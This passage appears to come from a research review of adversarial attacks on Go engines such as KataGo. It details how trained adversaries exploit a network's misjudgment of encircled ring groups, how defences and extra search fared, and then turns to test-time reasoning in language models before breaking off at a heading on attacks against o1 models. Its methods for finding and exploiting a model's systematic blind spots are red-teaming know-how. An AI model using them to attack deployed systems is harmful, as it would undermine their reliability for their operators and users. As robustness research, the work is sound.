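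The adversary takes one corner for itself and scatters hopeless stones over the rest of the board. KataGo, with an enormous lead by human standards, passes. The adversary passes too, the game ends, and most of KataGo's territory counts for nothing. This strategy won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. In a separate set of 250 games, KataGo predicted after its last move that it would win by an average of 135 points, but the next move ended the game and it lost by an average of 86. A mix-up about the rules doesn't explain the result, because KataGo had trained under these rules, among others, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its optional settings for more human-like play.

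Very little search was enough to stop this adversary. At 8 visits, its win rate fell to 15.3% with the policy-only model but was still 87.8% with the full-search model. The latter dropped to 8% at 16 visits, and from 32 visits on the adversary couldn't exploit KataGo at all. This is probably because KataGo loses just one move after its mistake. As soon as the search tries the opponent's pass, it reaches the end of the game, and the actual result replaces the network's mistaken estimate.

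Against the same victim at 8 visits, the adversary lost most of its games with one model of the victim and won most of them with the other. Its win rate can therefore fall because it predicts the victim badly, and not only because the victim plays better. This adversary had also trained only against a victim without search. Training against a searching victim might have made the attack work at somewhat larger search budgets, but nobody has shown that it would.

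Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick with a rule that stops KataGo from passing while there is anything left to play for. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this defended version, so they trained a new adversary against it.

### How the cyclic attack works

Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty takes the whole group off the board. A surrounded group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A surrounded group without two such points has to break out, connect to a safe group or capture some of the stones around it to survive.

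The new adversary first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones eventually form a ring. The adversary then slowly builds a wall around the ring, enclosing it between that wall and the dead-looking stones inside. Once the ring cannot escape, the adversary fills its liberties and captures it, which usually wins the game.

In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo searched 1,600 visits per move and estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary started the inner group at move 20 and the outer wall at move 74, then needed more than a hundred moves to close the wall. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones between the two with a simple move that, according to the expert, even someone who had played for a few months might have found.

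David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested a cause. To judge a group, the network has to pass information from stone to stone along it. In a ring, the information may travel around without any sign that it has returned to its starting point, so that the network counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. They changed or moved one or two stones to break the ring while keeping the score, the safety of the groups and the best move practically the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. In each pair, the largest differences inside the network appeared in the same few channels of one layer. The adversary also wins only on boards of at least 12×12, the sizes on which it manages to form a ring.

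These pairs amount to a consistency check aimed at a single error, one that checks on randomly sampled positions would almost never have found.

### Win rates up to ten million visits

The table shows results against KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary used 600 visits and the policy-only model throughout. The intervals are 95% Clopper–Pearson, which are exact for win counts and tend to be slightly wide.

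| KataGo visits per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10,000,000 | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The adversary's win rate clearly falls between 4,096 visits and a million. The further fall to 72% at ten million could be chance, since the two samples of 50 games are compatible with anything from a drop of about 26 points to a rise of about 6. An appendix to the paper mentions a win rate of 76.7% in connection with the ten-million-visit games. No number of wins out of 50 gives that percentage, so it probably comes from a different sample, but it lies well inside the interval around 72%. Even at the bottom of that interval, the adversary wins more than half its games.

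Wang and colleagues estimate that, in normal play, 512 visits of search make this network about 1,760 Elo points stronger than it is without search, and that it is superhuman from about 128 visits. Against the adversary, 4,096 visits raised KataGo's wins only from 0 to 27 in 1,000 games.

A search of ten million visits takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. At that speed, KataGo would need more than six days to play its half of a 300-move game. ELF OpenGo, another strong Go program, used about a hundredth as much search when it beat top professionals.

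The adversary's 72% win rate might have been lower against a slower search with one thread. To finish the games in reasonable time, Wang and colleagues ran 1,024 search threads at once, which tends to weaken play at a given visit count. The win rate might have been higher if the adversary had trained against larger search budgets. It never trained against a victim with more than 131,072 visits, about a seventy-sixth of the largest budget in the table.

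### Why the search finds the danger so late

For most of a typical game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99%. The estimate then drops sharply, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. By then the ring has usually been beyond saving for several moves.

This is an extreme case of correlated leaf errors. Almost every position in the search tree still contains the ring, and the network makes the same mistake in all of them. Its estimate becomes accurate only in lines where the capture has happened or is about to happen.

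The search also has little reason to follow those lines. While the ring looks safe, nearly every move by either side seems to lead to the same result. The values are then almost equal, and the selection rule divides the visits roughly in proportion to the policy. Suppose the capture takes four moves by the adversary and the policy gives each of them a probability of $p$. The share of visits that follow all four is about $p^4$, so the search has to make roughly

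$$N \approx \frac{1}{p^4}$$

visits before it reaches the capture once. This is 160,000 visits for $p = 0.05$ and 100 million for $p = 0.01$. These probabilities are invented, since Wang and colleagues don't report KataGo's policy for the attacking moves. But a network that rates the ring as safe would probably see little point in attacking it, so a low policy would come from the same error as the high value.

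In the real games too, the traps that beat stronger search took more moves to close, on average. For 25 of the adversary's wins over KataGo with ten million visits, the expert counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to save the game to the capture, assuming the fastest capture. The average was 8.4, compared with 6.4 in 25 wins by an earlier version of the adversary against weaker search. Six of those earlier traps took only three moves, while none of the traps at ten million visits took fewer than five.

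During training, the adversary found shallower attacks first. About 40% of the way through, it consistently beat KataGo playing without search by surrounding large groups, not always rings, and capturing them with almost no delay. That version won practically no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary later learned to build rings that take more moves to capture, and then began to win against search as well. Search had thus removed one class of exploits, but further training found a deeper one. The adversary won 65% of its games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days of training, and 94% after 1,206.

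Go programs had misjudged long sequences before. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, with almost no choice of moves for either side, and the outcome depends on what is at the far end. Programs can misread ladders even with thousands of simulations per move. KataGo's developers corrected the evaluation directly, rather than relying on a larger search, by writing separate code that reads ladders and gives the network the answer as an input.

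### More search in decisive positions

Wang and colleagues tested whether KataGo judges the rings better when it searches more, which win rates alone don't show. They took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, went back to its last chance to win each one, and recorded which move it preferred as they increased its search budget. They did the same for the six traps that closed in three moves.

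| Visits | Ten positions: winning move | Ten positions: inconclusive move | Ten positions: losing move | Six short traps: winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

An inconclusive move postpones the decision, for example by making a threat that the opponent has to answer. At 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions, so more search does improve its judgement, but the improvement takes many visits. Even among the six traps that close in three moves, KataGo solved none at 5,000 visits, and it needed between one million and 2.5 million visits to solve the last one.

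The adversary in these games was the earlier version, which had never trained against KataGo using more than 256 visits. The fully trained adversary produced positions that were harder for KataGo. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games in which this adversary had beaten KataGo at a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits for each. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. At the speed of the ten-million-visit games, each search would take more than four days.

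The sample is only five positions, all from games that KataGo had already lost with a large budget. The result is consistent with a billion visits solving between none and about half of such positions, but it rules out the idea that a thousand times more search reliably fixes these mistakes. In chess, by comparison, Leela's recommended-move failures became several times rarer with only eight times the search.

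### How much of the decline is better judgement

KataGo wins more games as its search grows, but part of the improvement comes from the adversary modeling KataGo by its policy network alone, without search, as with the passing trick. The adversary lost nine of 50 games in one set at a million visits. The expert found that in five of those losses, the adversary had already trapped a ring and was winning, then made a mistake that let KataGo escape.

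Wang and colleagues replayed those five positions with the model that simulates the victim's search, and the adversary found the winning move in every one. Two positions needed only 10 simulated visits, and the hardest needed 100,000. Winning all five games would have raised the adversary's win rate from 82% to 92%, but this is an upper estimate because it could have made another mistake later. The smaller simulations are practical, since 100 simulated visits at each step add only about 60,000 visits per move when the victim searches a million.

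KataGo's wins don't always show that it recognised the danger. In each of ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits, the adversary built a ring or something close to one. In four games, the adversary could have captured the ring but did not. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, but with moves that a player with a large lead might make anyway to finish the game.

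Wang and colleagues conclude that search is a useful way to make an engine more robust but won't make it fully robust on its own. They also say that search alone is unlikely to solve this weakness without revolutionary progress in hardware. The decisive positions are better evidence than the win rates that search helps, because they don't depend on how well the adversary predicts its victim. The strongest evidence that search isn't enough is the adversary's 72% win rate at ten million visits, together with the five positions where the weakness persisted at a billion.

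### An attack that needs little search

The adversary gains little from searching, because its network has already learned in training to exploit KataGo's misjudgment of rings. Against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own. More than 600 didn't help and may have made it weaker. The ten-million-visit victim therefore used more than 16,000 times as many visits as the adversary that beat it.

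Humans can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the public server, which ran a version of KataGo set up by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, a separate Go program, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

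The trained adversary does much worse against programs it didn't train against, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero with 40,000 visits and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. Its search was still predicting KataGo's moves in these games, whereas a person can adapt to an unfamiliar opponent. Since Pelrine won with the same plan, the low scores probably reflect the adversary's narrow training more than any better handling of rings by those programs. The human wins are hard to attribute to an accident in one network's weights, because several independently trained programs seem to share the error and a human opponent can induce it starting from the first move of a game.

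### An earlier attack on AlphaZero

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against DeepMind's own reproduction of AlphaZero, using a method similar to the one used against KataGo. The adversary learns from games against a fixed victim, and its search uses the victim's policy to predict its opponent's replies.

They first trained directly against two versions of AlphaZero that searched 800 simulations per move. The adversary won about 20% of its games against one and 40% against the other. The version that lost 40% was the stronger player, winning about 77% of the games between the two. As with the two Stockfish evaluations in the consistency tests, playing strength was a poor guide to reliability.

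They then trained gradually, starting with a victim that used one simulation and raising its budget in six steps to 800. This produced a win rate of around 90%, although the published text doesn't say at which budget. Wang and colleagues, citing a chart in the paper, give 90% without search and 65% at 800 visits. On those figures, gradual training raised the win rate at 800 simulations from somewhere between 20% and 40% to 65%. The first attempt alone would have made search seem to protect AlphaZero much better than it did.

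Nobody outside DeepMind can test this victim, and it never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues estimate, from comparisons with other programs, that its strength at 800 visits was somewhere between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman. The result at ten million visits adds new evidence because KataGo's strength at that budget isn't in doubt. The two win rates can't show which engine is more robust, since the adversaries were trained differently and played different victims.

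### Two games and two methods

No one appears to have published an attempt to train an adversary of this kind against Leela Chess Zero or Stockfish. Timbers and colleagues report results for Go, poker and several smaller games, but not for chess. Wang and colleagues say Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they propose attacks on strong systems in other games as future work.

The chess and Go studies differ in method as well as in game. In chess, researchers mostly sampled positions and counted contradictions, which became steadily rarer with more search. In Go, they trained an opponent to seek out the worst positions, and it kept winning. The difference in results may come entirely from the method, so it doesn't show that search works in chess and fails in Go. KataGo might have looked as consistent as Leela if researchers had only sampled ordinary positions, and Leela might have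 lost as often as KataGo to an attack that used 2,000 GPU-days.

There are also reasons to expect a real difference between chess and Go. A chess position often changes completely within a few moves, so a search has more chances to reach a clear result. A ring of stones in Go can stand for a hundred moves while the network evaluates it wrongly. The nearest equivalent in chess may be a fortress, which can also last a long time while the engine overestimates the attacker's chances. An engine that overrates a fortress usually gives up half a point by missing a win or a draw, and an adversary would need a way to turn that into a loss. Draws also make the measurement harder, because a chess engine that can always hold a draw gives its adversary no wins, even if its evaluations are badly wrong.

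Two experiments would help show whether the contrast between Leela and KataGo comes from the game or from the test method. The first would train an adversary against Leela with the same kind of curriculum and measure its score, including draws, as Leela's search budget rises from one node to several million. The second would run the rotation and reflection checks on KataGo over the same range of visits as the attack, using both positions from ordinary games and positions with rings. If KataGo's contradictions in ordinary positions fell as steeply as Leela's while the adversary against KataGo kept winning, the choice of method would account for most of the contrast. If the adversary against Leela stopped winning at a few thousand nodes, even after long training against larger budgets, that would be good evidence that search protects chess engines more than Go engines.

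## Search after defensive training in Go

Search can do little to correct a network that misjudges almost every position in the tree. Training the network on the attack could make search more useful, because the search could then find positions where the network evaluates the ring correctly. KataGo's developers began such training in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each defended network.

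### KataGo's training on ring positions

KataGo still learns from self-play, but some of its games now start from positions with a cyclic attack under way. Wang and colleagues report that David Wu chose the first positions by hand from the adversary's games. He added contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties, to teach the network what decides whether a ring survives. About 0.08% of games started this way at first, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more positions.

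The defence worked against the original adversary, especially in combination with search. The last network before defensive training lost all 50 test games at 200 visits per move. A network from May 2023 lost 5.9% of 2,000 games without search and none of 400 games at 1,600 visits. One plausible explanation is that the training only has to correct the evaluation a few moves before the capture, because a short search can then find the danger while KataGo can still save the ring.

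Wang and colleagues next fine-tuned the adversary by continuing its training against the new networks. This took 1,155 GPU-days, about half the compute used to train the original adversary. The fine-tuned version won 188 of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000. It still captured rings, but in the sample game they published, the ring had moved from the corner to the middle of one side. The adversary had also become more specialised, as its win rate against the undefended network fell from 97.3% to 55.8%.

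KataGo's December 2023 network had trained on more than three times as much data since the change as the May network. Tseng and colleagues beat it with two adversaries. They fine-tuned the first, continuous-adversary, against a series of KataGo versions over several months. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits by capturing rings that almost always had the same shape inside. The second, gift-adversary, won 91% at 512 visits by inducing KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

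In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training. Against the May 2024 network, the continuous-adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits dropped to 3%, and the gift-adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then used 293 GPU-days to fine-tune another adversary, the big-adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

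### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had to wait for someone to find each new attack. Tseng and colleagues automated the process by training a victim and an adversary in turn, starting from the undefended KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the improved victim. After nine rounds, the victim had used 282 GPU-days and the adversaries 5,114, so finding attacks took about 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

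In every round the victim learned to beat the adversary it had just faced, but it usually needed at least 16 visits. During the last round, its win rate against that adversary rose from 49% to 74% at 8 visits and stayed around 97% at 300 visits. As with KataGo, training and a small amount of search together almost stopped a known attack. The defence also reduced playing strength only slightly. At 4,096 visits, the final victim was about 107 Elo points weaker than the undefended network and still far stronger than any human.

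The ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits. All nine adversaries captured rings, and they differed mainly in the ring's size, its location and the stones inside it. A person who knew how to stop one would almost certainly know how to stop the others, but the victim did not generalise in this way.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries without access to the victims of the earlier rounds. The atari-adversary, which started from an early version of the original adversary, leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move. The stall-adversary, which started from the final version of the original, passes on its first few moves. Against the final victim, the atari-adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and the stall-adversary's win rate fell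 from 91% to 5%.

### A network without convolutions

The other defence changed the network's design instead of its training positions. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups, and that this rule might fail on large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it plays slightly below the best human level at 32,768 visits and at a superhuman level at 65,536.

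The original adversary, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a fine-tuned version won 78% at 65,536. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten KataGo by hand, also beat the transformer with a ring, in a game where it used 65,536 visits per move. Convolutions therefore can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because training only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore such positions, but they didn't test this.

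They also built a ring position on an 11×11 board that Black is winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, averaged over ten trials. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With the ring unbroken, the estimate was 6.5% at 2,048 visits, so four times the search corrected most of this mistake. However, the position is small and hand-made, and the same network still lost most of its games to the fine-tuned adversary even when the network had 32 times as many visits.

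### Win rates as the victim searches more

The table compares adversaries for which Wang and colleagues or Tseng and colleagues report results at two search budgets for the victim. The adversaries always used 600 visits. The last column shows how fast their odds of winning fall as the victim's search grows.

| Victim | Adversary | Win rate, smaller budget | Win rate, larger budget | Fall in log-odds per doubling |
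|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended KataGo | original | 97.3% at 4,096 | 72% at 10,000,000 | 0.23 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | fine-tuned original | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 0.31 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | continuous | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 0.40 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | big | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 0.21 |
| Nine-round victim | ninth-round | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 0.17 |
| Nine-round victim | atari | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 1.54 |
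| Nine-round victim | stall | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 1.75 |
| Vision transformer | fine-tuned original | – | 78% at 65,536 | – |

Percentages are hard to compare directly, because a win rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. Log-odds avoid this. If the adversary wins a share $a$ of its games, its odds are $a/(1-a)$, and the fall per doubling between budgets $N_1$ and $N_2$ is

$$s = \frac{\ln\dfrac{a_1}{1-a_1} - \ln\dfrac{a_2}{1-a_2}}{\log_2(N_2/N_1)}$$

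Against the May 2024 network, the big-adversary's odds of winning fall from 3 to about 1.27 as the budget grows from 4,096 to 65,536 visits. The natural logarithm of these odds falls from 1.10 to 0.24, a drop of 0.86 over four doublings, or 0.21 per doubling.

A value of 0.2 means that each doubling of the victim's search cuts the adversary's odds by about a fifth, and 0.4 means a cut of about a third. At the atari-adversary's rate of 1.5, each doubling cuts the odds by nearly four fifths.

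Each slope comes from only two points, and some of the samples are small. With 7 wins out of 40, the true win rate against the May 2023 network at 100,000 visits could be from about 7% to 33%, so the slope could be roughly 0.1 to 0.5. Tseng and colleagues' table of win rates gives no game counts. If each rate came from 100 games, a slope over four doublings would be uncertain by about ±0.15. Slopes from 0.17 to 0.40 would then be hard to tell apart, but the gap between them and 1.5 is much too large to be due to chance.

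On these figures, KataGo's defensive training did not clearly make extra search more effective against new attacks. The three trained KataGo networks have slopes of 0.21 to 0.40 per doubling of visits, against 0.23 for the undefended one, and the nine-round victim has the lowest slope of all. The defences did lower the adversaries' win rate at a given search budget. The big-adversary won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. At a slope of 0.23, the undefended network would need about six million visits to hold the original adversary to the same win rate, so the training had roughly the same effect as 1,500 times as much search. The comparison is rough because the adversaries trained for different lengths of time and against different search budgets.

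A small difference in slope greatly changes how much search a defended network needs to be safe. If the trends continued in a straight line, the December 2023 network would need about two million visits to hold the continuous-adversary to a 5% win rate, and the May 2024 network would need about two billion against the big-adversary. Both estimates are unreliable because the slopes are so uncertain. But the May 2024 network lost most of its games even at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times the 64 visits at which Tseng and colleagues estimate it to be superhuman.

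KataGo didn't necessarily become easier to attack between December 2023 and May 2024, even though the win rates in the table are higher against the later network. The big-adversary was a stronger attacker than the continuous-adversary. At 65,536 visits, it won 35% of games against the December network, compared with 27% for the continuous-adversary, although it had trained only against the May network. It also needed about a quarter as much fine-tuning.

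### Inference-compute robustness

Tseng and colleagues define inference-compute robustness as the rate at which a victim's win rate against an adversary rises as the victim gets more inference-time compute. This rate depends on the adversary, so they also propose an overall measure, the slowest rise across a set of possible adversaries. An engine with high robustness by this measure could correct its weaknesses by using more compute, whichever adversary exploited them.

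To judge whether a rise is slow, the researchers compare it with a baseline, the rise when the victim plays a copy of itself whose search budget stays fixed. More search helps the victim in these games too. The overall measure is the slowest rise against any possible opponent, and the copy is one of those opponents, so the measure can't exceed the baseline.

Every defended victim needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat the copy of itself, even though these adversaries play worse Go than an amateur. Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of the defended victims has strong inference-compute robustness, although they found the victims fairly robust in this sense against the gift-adversary and the atari-adversary.

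An adversary's curve can lie above the baseline because it starts higher or because it falls more slowly, and log-odds help to distinguish the two. On the Elo scale, a difference of $d$ points corresponds to log-odds of $d \ln 10 / 400$. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the undefended KataGo network is rated 2,738 without search and about 5,124 at 4,096 visits, a gain of roughly 200 points per doubling. Against an ordinary opponent of fixed strength, that gain would reduce the opponent's log-odds of winning by about 1.1 per doubling. Search usually brings smaller gains at larger budgets, and they estimate that the transformer gains only 111 points, or 0.64 in log-odds, between 32,768 and 65,536 visits.

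The adversaries that survived large search budgets started higher and also declined more slowly, losing only 0.17 to 0.40 per doubling. The atari-adversary lost 1.5 per doubling, at least as steep a decline as an ordinary opponent's, so extra search helped the victim as much against this exploit as it does in normal play.

Taking the slowest rise over all adversaries matters in practice. A developer who tested the nine-round victim only against the atari-adversary and the stall-adversary would have seen it win about 95% of the games at 4,096 visits, and search would have seemed to fix the network completely. But the ninth-round adversary won 59% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits, and still won 42% at 65,536. Since nobody can test every possible adversary, the measured value may overstate the true robustness but cannot understate it.

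A defence can also increase the minimum computation needed to train an adversary with a given win rate, which Tseng and colleagues call training-compute robustness. The defences achieved more by this measure. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that a 90% win rate against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 GPU-days of fine-tuning, several times the computation used for the whole original attack. The big-adversary later reached 75% against a newer network with far less fine-tuning, though it started from the version that Wang and colleagues had already fine-tuned.

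### The adversary's own search budget

The gift-adversary, the atari-adversary and the stall-adversary achieved their high win rates with 600 visits against victims that used 512, so they might have won simply by searching more. Tseng and colleagues therefore kept the victim at 512 visits and reduced the adversary's budget.

With 64 visits, an eighth as many as the victim used, the three adversaries won between 55% and 91% of their games. The stall-adversary did as well with 64 visits as with 600. Without any search, the adversaries won 13% to 29%, a large drop but still remarkable for programs that play ordinary Go so badly. Search helps these adversaries, but they can win without searching more than the victim.

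The experiment does not rule out a weaker version of the objection. The adversaries' win rates collapse once the victim has several thousand visits, and a much larger search budget for the adversaries might restore some of them. The original adversary gained nothing from more than 600 visits, but it had learned a different attack. As with the original adversary, part of the collapse could come from the adversaries' bad predictions of the victim's moves. A few hundred games in which the atari-adversary simulated part of its victim's search would show how much this matters.

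### Why some attacks fade with search

The atari-adversary and the stall-adversary also capture rings, so capturing a ring isn't enough for an attack to keep working against a deep search. Tseng and colleagues suggest several explanations but tested none of them directly.

The atari-adversary punishes its victim's mistake on the next move. It induces the victim to build a ring with several bamboo joints, which are pairs of stones that face each other across a gap. Such a joint is normally safe because the owner can answer a move on one side of the gap by playing on the other. At the end of the attack, the adversary threatens to split one of the joints. The victim repairs it when it should capture some of the surrounding stones, and then loses the whole ring. A search that examines this line finds the loss almost at once.

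The gift attack also has a short, fixed length, whereas the delay before the capture in the original attack is longer and can vary. The gift attack works only if the victim rates the local exchange highly enough to play it but doesn't search deeply enough to find the result. If other parts of the board are more valuable, the victim plays there instead. Otherwise, it predicts that the adversary will continue locally and searches those moves more deeply. Pelrine reproduced the attack by hand when KataGo didn't search, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits.

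A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an Alignment Forum summary of the research, similarly guessed that the gift and atari attacks delay the collapse just long enough that the network alone fails to detect it. This also fits the passing trick, which a very small search prevented. But it doesn't obviously explain the stall-adversary, whose rings resemble those of the original attack. Researchers could test the guess by counting the moves between the victim's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself in games of all these adversaries. If the guess is right, the count should be clearly higher for adversaries that still win against large search budgets.

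Another possible explanation is that the adversaries that lasted had trained for longer. Counting the training of the networks they started from, the continuous-adversary, the big-adversary and the ninth-round adversary each used more than 3,600 GPU-days, while the gift-adversary, the atari-adversary and the stall-adversary each used less than 2,500. The two groups don't overlap, but they include only six adversaries. The original adversary is also a partial counterexample. It learned an attack that worked at ten million visits in only 2,223 GPU-days, although its victim had no defence and searched far more during training.

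The starting point may also matter. The gift-adversary and the atari-adversary started from an early version of the original adversary that couldn't yet beat KataGo with search. The three that lasted started from versions that already beat strong search, which may have kept them from learning fragile tricks. The stall-adversary is an exception to this pattern too. Tseng and colleagues expected it to be more potent than the atari-adversary because it started from the finished original, and were surprised when it failed at large budgets.

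The victim's search budget during training doesn't explain the difference. All six adversaries trained against victims using at most about a thousand visits, yet three of them learned attacks that work at 65,536 visits.

If training is the main cause, the atari-adversary's 4% reflects an unfinished attack more than the victim's defences. The atari-adversary's progress had levelled off, but the original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Tseng and colleagues therefore decline to call the nine-round victim invulnerable to attacks of this type at large budgets.

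Some attacks also carry over to other networks better than others. The ninth-round adversary had never trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, but won 66% of games against it at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. The atari-adversary won only 4% at 256 visits. The December network had gone through different defensive training from the network the ninth-round adversary had trained against, so that adversary had probably found an error that neither kind of training removed. Its log-odds of beating the December network fell by about 0.3 per doubling of visits, within the range of the other lasting attacks.

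### Hybrid and newer networks

Better architectures might still reduce the error at its source. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional blocks, which pick out local patterns, with transformer blocks, which connect distant parts of the board. They trained a ten-block version and, for comparison, a ten-block purely convolutional network on the same million games by strong human players.

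Both networks then played the original cyclic adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring, playing 30 games from each. The adversary won 70.44% of its games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet. ResTNet also predicted whether a player can escape from a ladder with 80% accuracy, compared with 59% for the convolutional network.

This is good evidence that architecture affects how a network handles a known attack, but weak evidence that the hybrid is robust. The adversary had trained against KataGo, not ResTNet. Before fine-tuning, the same adversary had won only 2.5% of its games against Tseng and colleagues' transformer, which turned out to be highly vulnerable. The 720 games come from just 24 openings, so they provide less evidence than 720 independent games would. Ju and colleagues didn't vary the search budget, so it's unclear whether ResTNet makes search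 more effective.

The test of how accurately the networks evaluate rings is less encouraging than the win rates. Each network predicted who would own the points of the ring at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error fell from 2.58 for the convolutional network to 1.07 for ResTNet. ResTNet's predictions were therefore much less confidently wrong, but on average they were still no better than predicting 0 everywhere, which would give an error of 1. The improvement could still be enough to help a search, because a search is more likely to examine the attack when the evaluation is uncertain than when it is confidently wrong.

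KataGo has changed since these tests. In May 2024, its developers began releasing networks with a larger architecture, which Tseng and colleagues left out because their modified software didn't support it. In April 2025, the developers released version 1.16.0, which records data for training experimental outputs that value individual moves. They also published networks from outside contributors, including one for boards of up to 50×50 points. In a more recent release, they reportedly added support for transformers and described them as generally much stronger for the same computation.

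Greater strength alone is not evidence that these networks judge rings better. Tseng and colleagues' transformer became both stronger at normal Go and more vulnerable to the original adversary as it trained. Beating an older adversary would not prove that they do either. The May 2024 network beat the continuous-adversary in 97% of games at 4,096 visits but lost 75% to the big-adversary.

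## Longer reasoning in language models

Language models can also spend more computation on a problem without any change to their networks. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and users can often choose how much it reasons. Developers measure the length of this reasoning in tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces one at a time. If the results from Go also hold for language models, longer reasoning should remove many mistakes but leave some a determined attacker can still exploit.

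A reasoning model resembles a game engine in that both get their judgements from a fixed network, so extra computation mostly combines more outputs of the same network. A language model that misreads one kind of input may misread it at every step of its reasoning, just as KataGo misjudges a ring of stones in nearly every position of its search tree.

But an engine also has exact rules. No line in its tree contains an illegal move, and when a line reaches the end of the game, the true result replaces the network's estimate. A language model uses the same network to write each step and to check it, and it usually has no definitive result, such as checkmate, to check against. Its earlier mistakes also stay in the text it continues from, whereas an engine can abandon a bad line and start again from the root.

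Reasoning in text also has an advantage, because a model can change its method. A human player who doubts whether a ring is safe counts its liberties one by one. A language model could in principle write out this count, while KataGo can only try more moves.

Tools supply some of the checks that text reasoning lacks. A model can run a program it has written to see whether it works, and a proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules. This proof check is as reliable as the final result of a chess game, but it applies to the formal statement, which may poorly translate the original problem.

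### Reasoning, voting and checking

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists samples, reasoning steps, search depth, rounds of verification and tool calls as forms of inference-time compute. These forms have different effects on systematic errors, so a result for one doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

The simplest way to use more compute is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. *s1* (2025) introduced budget forcing, which controls the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a set point or adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue. *s1* reports that, with the methods it examined, performance eventually levelled off, or the method failed because the length became hard to control or the text no longer fitted into the model's input.

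Another option is to sample many answers and take a majority vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. With 101 samples, the majority is right about 98% of the time if $p = 0.6$ and about 2% of the time if $p = 0.4$. Voting therefore removes occasional errors, but on questions the model usually gets wrong, it makes the model wrong almost every time.

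A checker can rescue answers that the model rarely gives. If only one sample in a hundred is right, 300 samples contain at least one right answer about 95% of the time, and a perfect checker will find it. An imperfect checker is much less useful. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability $f$. The chance that an accepted answer is right is then

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

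For $p = 0.01$ and $f = 0.05$, this is about 17%, no matter how many samples the model draws. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) likewise lists feedback accuracy among the factors that determine how much extra compute helps.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes repeated sampling as the most common way to scale up inference. But the main experiments on attacks have tested longer reasoning by a single model.

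### Attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini

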